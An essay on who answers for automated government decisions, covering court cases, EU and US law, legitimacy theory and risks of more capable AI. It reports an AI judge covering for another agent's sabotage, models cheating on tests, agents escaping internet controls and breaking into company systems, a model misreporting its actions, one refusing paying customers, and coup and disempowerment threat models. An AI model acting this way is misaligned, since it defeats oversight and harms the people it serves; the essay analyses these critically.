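Lawmakers can decide in advance who answers for a machine's decisions. Australian social security law, for example, treats a decision made by a computer program as a decision of the head of the department. A 2018 case shows what can happen without such a rule. The Australian Taxation Office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. A federal court ruled by two votes to one that the letter did not contain a binding decision, because no official had gone through the process of making one.

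People can also take responsibility voluntarily. Nyholm and Lang argue that people in health care who use AI systems they can't inspect should accept some responsibility for the systems' mistakes, even where they don't strictly deserve blame. That would be decent of them, but patients shouldn't have to depend on someone volunteering.

DeBardeleben agrees that the organisation using a system should be liable, but he points out that liability mostly takes effect after the harm. It doesn't stop an agent from taking a harmful shortcut unless the organisation builds in a check beforehand. He proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve it, and that the second process must be different enough to catch what the first missed. He cites a simulated experiment by Anthropic in which an AI judge failed to report another agent's sabotage because it shared that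 agent's objection to the work.

Liability is also a weaker deterrent for governments than for companies. A company's owners lose money when it pays damages, but a ministry pays with taxpayers' money, including money from some of the people it harmed.

### A losing bidder

To test these arguments, suppose a city invites bids for a contract to resurface its roads and awards up to 60 points for price and 40 for quality. The cheapest bid gets all 60 points for price, and the others get proportionally fewer. A language model scores the bids for quality, and an official approves the result. The model misreads one company's ten-year guarantee as ten months, so the company loses 4 points.

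| | Winning company | Losing company, as scored | Losing company, scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €1.00 million | €1.05 million | €1.05 million |
| Points for price | 60.0 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Points for quality | 30.0 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Total | 90.0 | 87.1 | 91.1 |

The developer knew that the model would misread a few bids in every thousand, but not that it would misread this one. The official trusted a system that was nearly always right. Matthias would probably see a responsibility gap here, and Elish would expect the official to get the blame. The plans for Albania's Diella include a similar official. According to *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (2025), a note by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, a human expert would review the system's recommendations at each of four stages, and the system would record how it reached them.

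The city bought the software, used it and will sign the contract, so the bidder doesn't need to settle the philosophical question. For contracts above a certain value, EU law requires public buyers to give losing bidders reasons and then usually wait at least ten days before signing. If the reasons mention a ten-month guarantee, the bidder can point out the mistake before the city signs. The liability reply works as well here as it would if an official had misread the guarantee.

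It works less well if the model consistently gives lower scores to bids written in plain language. Each set of reasons might then look sensible, and the company would have to compare hundreds of bids to discover the pattern. The city would still be liable in theory, but the company couldn't prove its case without the records, so a law that made the city responsible would also need to give an independent auditor access to those records.

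### What European law requires

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, or that the person has explicitly agreed to.

An obvious way around the rule is to have software produce a score and let somebody else announce the decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A German woman couldn't get a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave a negative assessment of her. SCHUFA told her the score but refused to reveal how it had weighted her data, and argued that its customers made the decisions. The national court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.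 The Court of Justice ruled that a score this decisive is itself an automated decision.

Software in Poland sorted unemployed people into groups, and by the same reasoning those assignments would probably count as decisions, since clerks changed so few of them. But the ruling leaves unclear how often an official must disagree with a score before it stops being decisive.

A second ruling dealt with how automated decisions must be explained. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) says the customer must be able to understand which of his data the assessment used and how. Giving him the algorithm isn't enough, but it may help to tell him how much different data would have changed the result. If the credit agency claims that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it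 must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much he may see.

This kind of explanation would help the woman whose employer had misspelt her name. If the agency told her that it would have continued her payments had the names matched, she could find the mistake herself. The explanation would help less if the agency told her that it would have paid her had she not been a beekeeper. She would then know that the decision was unfair, but would have nothing to correct.

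Governments can get around Article 22 more easily than companies can, because they can pass a law that authorises their own automated decisions. The Court added that any such law must let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the result. German administrative law is stricter, allowing fully automated decisions only where a law permits them and officials have no discretion. This excludes many of the cases where governments might most want to use a learning system.

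Article 22 may also become weaker. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects to a European Commission proposal to stop treating it as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that an early draft by the member states left that change out. The member states agreed their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks will start once the European Parliament also has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing article applies until the talks finish.

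The EU's AI Act regulates systems before they harm anybody. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets public benefits. Developers of such systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Agencies that use the systems must assign trained people to oversee them, keep logs, and tell those affected that a high-risk system is involved. Regulators can fine companies that break these rules, but each country decides to what extent regulators can fine its public bodies.

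Agencies were supposed to meet these duties from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law it adopted on 29 June 2026 (Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

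Neither law would help the road company much. Article 22 protects only human beings, so it might help a self-employed builder but not a firm. The AI Act doesn't list scoring bids as a high-risk use. The company's best protection is ordinary procurement law, which requires the city to give reasons for its decision whether a person or a machine scored the bids.

### Due process and delegation in the United States

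The US Constitution forbids the government to take people's property, which can include their benefits, without due process. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) the Supreme Court set out three things to weigh when deciding how much process a person should get: how much she stands to lose, how far an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the safeguard would cost the government. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without first getting a hearing. The Court ruled against him, partly because it thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for such decisions.

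On this test, greater accuracy weakens the case for a hearing. Suppose an agency wants to stop 10,000 people's payments. If 85% of its decisions are wrong, as with Michigan's automatic fraud findings, 10,000 hearings could save up to 8,500 people from a wrongful loss. If 1% are wrong, the same hearings could save at most 100. Giving accuracy this weight is reasonable if someone independent has measured the error rate, but not if the agency merely claims to be accurate.

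Secrecy can also violate due process. Houston's school district rated teachers with a company's confidential software, which estimated their effect on pupils' test scores, and could dismiss those with low ratings. Teachers had no way to check their ratings. When somebody found a mistake, the district didn't recalculate the ratings, because correcting one teacher's might have changed others'. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, and the district settled.

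US legislators have also long delegated decisions to experts they can't fully supervise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws lessons from how Congress and the courts control government agencies. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be very explicit when delegating a question of major importance. The agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons, not ones it thought of later. It must usually publish a proposed rule and consider the public's comments. A judge who knows nothing about car safety can still notice that a regulator ignored an obvious alternative, as the Supreme Court did in 1983 when officials dropped a safety rule without properly considering airbags.

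Caputo writes about using AI to regulate AI and calls his analysis preliminary, but most of his lessons would also apply to a benefits office. Programmers who turn a law into software can easily create a new rule by accident, and asking for public comments might catch it. Chen's experiment suggests that the hardest requirement for a language model to meet would be giving its true reasons. Caputo hopes that research into how models work will eventually make their reasons easier to verify than those of human agencies. That is possible, but a court couldn't rely on it yet.

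Unlike a machine, an agency consists of people who can refuse an order, warn a journalist or testify to Congress. When courts trust an agency that followed the right procedure, they are partly trusting that somebody inside would have objected to a fraud.

### Australia after Robodebt

The Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that Australia consider a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain in plain language how they use automation, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also suggested giving a public body the power to audit these systems. The government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, and began consulting on a framework in late 2024.

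In 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions and revived a council that looks for problems across the appeals system. Such a council might have noticed the pattern in Robodebt's defeats sooner. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must disclose the kinds of significant decisions that software makes, or helps make, using personal information. This may help lawyers and journalists more than benefit recipients, few of whom read privacy policies.

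### Would a perfect machine have the right to rule?

Even if all of these problems disappeared and a machine made no errors, people wouldn't necessarily be obliged to obey it. Philosophers disagree about how much legitimacy, the right to rule, depends on making good decisions.

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know more about which these are, but he argues that their expertise doesn't give them the right to issue orders. A neighbour who knows exactly what you should eat, for example, has no right to choose your dinner.

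In Estlund's view, political power must have a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people will disagree about who the experts are. Results still matter to him. Part of his case for democracy is that it tends to make better decisions than chance, without requiring anyone to accept that their neighbours are wiser than they are.

Obeying a machine, unlike obeying a human expert, wouldn't mean that one citizen's judgement counted for more than another's. This removes some of the insult in Estlund's examples. But somebody would have to choose the machine and its aim, and people would disagree about those choices in the same way.

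John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), is more worried that people won't understand a machine's decisions. Suppose a machine closes a town's hospital because it has calculated that the region will have fewer deaths if patients travel to a larger one. If the residents can't follow the calculation, they can't find a mistake in it or argue that it ignores something they care about, so they can only obey or refuse. People could resist such systems, for example by insisting on human review, or adapt to them, for example by working more closely with machines. Danaher doubts that either would solve the problem without sacrificing other things people value.

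Instrumentalists think this gives too much weight to procedure. Richard Arneson argues that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over others, and that the best system of government is the one with the best results. If closing the hospital saves 100 lives a year, the residents' wish to take part in the decision has to be weighed against those lives. Most citizens can't follow their central bank's economic models either, and few think this makes its interest rates illegitimate.

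Joseph Raz gave a more limited version of the argument. He held that an authority is normally legitimate if people act on their own reasons better by following it than by using their own judgement. A driver who wants to cross a junction safely does better to obey the traffic lights, even if she has no idea how the software times them. But he made an exception for cases where deciding for oneself matters more than deciding correctly. Marriage is an obvious example, and a country's constitution may be another. Many respondents to the Global Dialogues survey would apparently extend the exception to the rules everyone lives under, although a poll can't settle a moral question.

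The instrumentalist argument is strongest in an imaginary case where everyone knows that the machine is perfect. In any real case, supporters would have to show that the machine's results were good, which would require critics free to publish its failures and a way to compare its decisions with alternatives. A machine that nobody could overrule would make that evidence much harder to collect, so even people who care only about results have a reason to keep the power to remove it.

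A central bank has its powers because a legislature granted them, and the legislature can change or revoke them. A parliament could grant a machine authority in the same way, for a limited task and a limited time. Estlund's argument doesn't rule this out, because the authority would come from the parliament and not from the machine's expertise. Danaher's objection would still apply, since members of parliament who couldn't follow the machine's reasoning would find it hard to judge whether to renew that authority.

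## Would more capable systems remove the problem or enlarge it?

More capable systems will probably replace the ones described so far. Optimists expect this to remove much of the trouble, and recent progress gives them good reasons. METR's 50% time horizon measures how long a task would take a human expert if a model can complete it half the time. For leading models, it rose from about 4 minutes to 12 hours in three years. A government that rejected AI in 2023 because the systems lost track of long tasks would have to reconsider.

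More capable systems might also be better at working out what people want. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an advanced AI should pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He called this coherent extrapolated volition. The system would act only where these improved wishes largely agree. Ana, Ben and Chloe, who couldn't agree on how to spend their town's money, might all choose the clinic once they knew how many neighbours went without a doctor.

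People wouldn't have to write the aim down, but they would still have to decide whose wishes count and how far to extrapolate them. They couldn't check the system's answer by asking people what they want, because the answer is supposed to differ from what people say now. Yudkowsky himself later wrote that the idea was too complicated to be the aim of the first advanced AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more modest in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He suggested that AI could make the law more impartial without replacing judges and help people claim the public services they are entitled to. He expected AI to improve health almost by its nature, but saw no strong reason to expect it to do the same for democracy and peace.

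### What capability can fix

More capable systems would prevent many errors, as optimists expect. A better model is less likely to misread a ten-year guarantee as ten months. It may also reduce errors that come from missing information, because a capable agent could phone employers and ask for payslips, as a good official would. But a state that wanted fewer mistakes would then always have a reason to examine more of people's private records, such as their bank accounts.

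Other problems would remain. No system can have data on a factory closure that hasn't happened yet, and a better model couldn't escape the conflict between different kinds of fairness unless its predictions were perfect. If a ministry tells a system to minimise spending, a more capable system will do so more effectively, whether or not that is the right goal.

### Why competence does not secure aims

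In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A con artist, for example, may understand his victim's hopes better than her friends do and use that understanding to rob her. Some philosophers reply that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved by it. That may be true of some minds, but nobody has shown that it is true of the systems developers train.

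Language models have learned a great deal from human writing about what people want. This gives optimists a better reply, but the models don't always act on what they have learned. METR found in 2025 that models that had cheated on its tests would acknowledge, when asked, that users wouldn't have wanted this. Their training had apparently rewarded high scores more reliably than doing what people wanted.

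In July 2026 the same fault had consequences outside the laboratory. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI reports that the agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then broke into OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI calls this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an attack that lasted several days and that the agents coordinated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

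These agents were capable enough that an ordinary kind of cheating led to a break-in at another company, an incident OpenAI called a "warning shot". A weaker agent would have failed the test and done no harm.

It does not measure how often agents in normal use would behave this way. Joshua Saxe, a security specialist quoted by Scientific American, considered the testing "totally normal" but thought the models' ability had changed. The companies disclosed only limited damage, and OpenAI believes the safeguards on its commercial products would have detected the attack. *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, a blog post by ndurner, relays a more general reply that developers have already fixed smaller versions of the problem, such as cheating on coding tests, and will fix each new one. They may, but a government would want to know what each new version does before developers fix it.

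OpenAI caught the next problem earlier and shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but worse at staying within users' limits. In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done. Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off.

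The trade-off exists because persistence and overstepping are hard to separate. An agent helping a family apply for housing should try again when a form won't load, but it shouldn't log in with an official's password. Both would get it past the obstacle, but it has permission only for the first. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, may have been too cautious when it turned away paying customers in Andon Labs' business test.

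The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). The institute thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this.

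### One system everywhere

Even a system with the right aim and a low error rate could be dangerous if it ran everything. Imagine a country with 100 regions. People run each region, and each region has a 2% chance of failing badly in any year, independently of the others. One AI system could run them all instead, with a 1% chance each year of a fault that makes every region fail together.

| In one year | People | One system |
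|---|---|---|
| Expected number of failed regions | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that no region fails | 13% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | about 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

The machine halves the expected number of failures, and in most years nothing goes wrong. But over 50 years, there is a 39% chance that the whole country fails at least once.

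Such correlated failures are worse than the same number of separate ones. When two regions fail, the other 98 can send food, money and experienced officials, but when all 100 fail, no region is left to help. If the damage grew with the square of the number of failed regions, the expected damage would be about 6 units a year with people in charge and 100 with the machine. A fault that hit every region alike would also be harder to notice, because no region would be doing better.

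The example makes people look more reliable than they are, because they don't fail independently. Regional leaders borrow from the same banks and follow the same policy fashions. In the Dutch childcare scandal, for example, officials followed the same harsh reading of the law for years.

A country could spread the risk by using several systems. If five systems each ran 20 regions, and each had an independent 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failed regions would still be one, but the chance of all 100 failing would fall to one in ten billion.

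That calculation fails if different models make the same mistakes, and they often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

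Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes. More accurate models did too, even when different companies had built them. If this continues, models will make fewer mistakes as they improve, but those mistakes will be more alike, and buying from several suppliers will protect a government less than it seems to.

These figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often models fail at the same time. People, like models, also choose some wrong answers more often than others. But newer evidence points the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Weaker models probably lowered the vote's accuracy too. At least one of the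 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a judge who consulted them all would have no way to know which was right.

Using one model to check another has the same problem. Kim and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, and the graders overrated models less accurate than themselves. A grader that had made the same mistake counted the wrong answer as right.

They also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 employers chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the employers used a variety of language models, about 20% got none, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable. In a second simulation, each employer could hire only one person. There, applicants who found jobs did better when all the employers used the same model, because the favourites had more offers to choose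 from. A family looking for emergency housing is more like the applicants in the first simulation, because it has nowhere else to apply if every council's software rejects it for the same reason.

### Losing control without a breakdown

People could also lose control of their governments without any system failing. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that voting is only one reason states serve their citizens. States also need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. A government that ruins its workers loses revenue, and soldiers ordered to fire on their neighbours may refuse.

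If AI did most of the work, taxes on its profits could fund the state, and machines could staff government offices and the police. Elections might continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring voters. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. They think competition would drive this shift, because a company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind one that didn't. Companies that grew rich from AI could use their money to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

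Norway is a partial counterexample, since it found oil and remained democratic. But it was already a stable democracy when the oil money arrived, and a government with oil still needs people to serve as police.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. In reality, people organise, protest and change their minds, and governments change course. Changes in public opinion already give his objection some support. In a YouGov poll reported in The National's *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair* (2026), one in three people in the UK placed AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction, up from 15% a year earlier.

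Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness is unlikely. But his alternative isn't very comforting, because he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict. Resistance would also have to come early, because strikes work only while employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which employers no longer do.

In his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects machine learning to be better at raising what people can measure than at achieving what they care about. Suppose a police force uses it to reduce reported crime and make residents feel safer. At first the streets become safer. Later the system gets better results on both measures by discouraging complaints and keeping failures out of the news. This is a case of Goodhart's law that is harder to detect, because the system now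 influences the information people would use to notice the problem.

People do notice bad measures. Researchers found one by comparing hospital patients' costs with their illnesses, and the comparison worked because the software had no influence over the measure of illness. Christiano's scenario becomes more likely as fewer such independent measures remain, so a government that used AI to fight crime would benefit from keeping a crime survey that the AI didn't run.

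Another danger is that people could use a system that works without error to seize power. In August 1991, the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament, and the troops refused. An automated force might obey whoever controlled it, and if it made no errors, the coup would be more likely to succeed. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could seize power with systems that were loyal to one leader, had secret loyalties built in, or were available to nobody else.

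Proposed safeguards against a coup include training systems to refuse illegal orders and having independent experts check them for hidden loyalties. A coup would also be harder if several rival institutions had equally good systems. But a system trained to refuse illegal orders might misread the law and refuse a legitimate order to shut down.

### Errors that nobody can reverse

All of these dangers are worse if people can't undo them. Suppose a ministry lets a system decide every benefit claim and discovers a serious fault 15 years later. By then, most of the officials who knew how to decide claims have retired. The recent records contain only the system's own decisions, and the tax and housing departments have built software that depends on those decisions. Switching the system off could leave millions of people without money, so the ministry keeps it running despite the fault.

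The aim could become fixed in the same way, which the philosopher William MacAskill calls value lock-in. If British lawmakers had given a perfect machine their aims in 1800, it would have protected slavery in the colonies and kept women from voting, without ever making an error by those aims. People later changed those aims by arguing with the people in power and replacing them.

Software is in some ways easier to change than a constitution or a generation of officials, because one update can reach every office overnight. But someone must have the authority to order the update and the knowledge to write it.

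### Britain as a test

Britain is an early test of whether a government can come to depend on AI without the public noticing. In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) reports that an act of parliament contains text written by a language model, and that the officials who knew decided not to announce it. He also reports that AI helped analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, which set budgets for schools, hospitals and housing.

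Most of Dunn's sources are anonymous, and neither case shows that a machine made the decision. Ministers and MPs could still read the text and argue about the budgets. The general policy is also public, since the chancellor said in a public lecture that Britain should adopt AI faster than any other major economy. But the public can't easily see where departments use AI or how much their decisions depend on it.

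Dependence can grow without anybody choosing it. In 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that AI can do better, faster and to the same standard. In *Can AI do it better?*, de Minckwitz, a former government adviser, welcomes the idea and hopes for a civil service rebuilt around AI and defined less by its headcount than by what it can do. The rule is sensible for any single task, but it leaves out whether the department could still do its job without the software after a thousand such handovers. A rebuilt department can't easily return to its old way of working, yet Dunn reports that Matt Clifford, who advised the government on AI, expected savings only from "ripping up" and rebuilding parts of the state.

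Computer Weekly's *How to make AI work for Britain* calls a version of this "silent lock-in". Its author, Alan Brown, worries about uncoordinated systems and weak buyers, not the end of democracy. He wants each organisation to employ a few people who understand the technology well enough to refuse a supplier, which would also help preserve the ability to switch.

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wants to go further and build AI into the centre of government. Under the institute's plan, The National reports, AI would identify threats and test policies, and politicians would still make the decisions. This division of work is reasonable if ministers have another source of advice. If one system describes the problem, drafts the options and predicts their results, a minister can choose only from what that system produces.

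By the end of 2026, Burnham had taken personal charge of the government's response to AI risks after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and the letter from the AI Security Institute, although the subject had seemed "largely peripheral" to him in July, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* (2026). This is the sort of pushback Jedlička expects. But Burnham was reacting to an attack and a warning about future models, not to how much ordinary ministries already rely on AI.

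### When is it rational to delegate?

People often hand decisions to imperfect agents, such as financial advisers who charge too much. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) work out when this makes sense. It depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its aims are to those of the person delegating, and its reach, meaning the decisions and options open to it.

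In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. If she always opens it, she gets 2 on average. Bob knows more, because he can rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. If he wanted exactly what Alice wants, letting him decide would raise her average to about 2.33. But half the time opening the box gives Bob a private bonus of 4, and the other half it gives him a private penalty of 3. He opens it too often in the first case and too rarely in the second, which lowers Alice's average to about 1.92, so she should decide for herself.

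Greater reach can instead make delegating worthwhile, even for a fee. In another example, Alice faces one of three boxes at random and averages 0.67 by opening only those worth opening. Bob has the same aims and information but can also open two better boxes, so he averages 1.9. If Alice let Bob choose for her and paid him 1 each time, she would still average 0.9, more than she gets on her own.

Bob's fee is a small conflict of interest in a known setting. The requirements are much stricter if Alice must let him make any decision that might arise. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, letting him do so is rational only if his preferences between actions match those Alice would have if she knew his beliefs and desires. Otherwise, she would do better to make at least one possible decision herself.

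A machine that sorts letters or helps to read mammograms handles only one kind of decision. Letting a machine govern a society is close to handing over every decision, and would require almost perfect agreement about aims.

The theory simplifies a great deal. It treats Alice and Bob as perfectly rational, but language models can give different answers to the same question. It also treats Alice as one person with one set of wishes, while a society has many people who want different things. Alice needs some idea of how far Bob's aims differ from hers, which OpenAI learned about GPT-6.1 Astra only through testing. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that reach can do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had found options that nobody meant to give them.

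Herrmann and colleagues suggest that Alice could learn by experience, sometimes delegating and sometimes deciding for herself, and keeping whichever works better. They think this suits repeated, low-stakes decisions and becomes less useful as the stakes rise. This approach also requires that Alice can still open the box herself. A ministry that dismisses its experienced officials can't go back to deciding claims without the machine, so it should weigh the loss of that option before it delegates.
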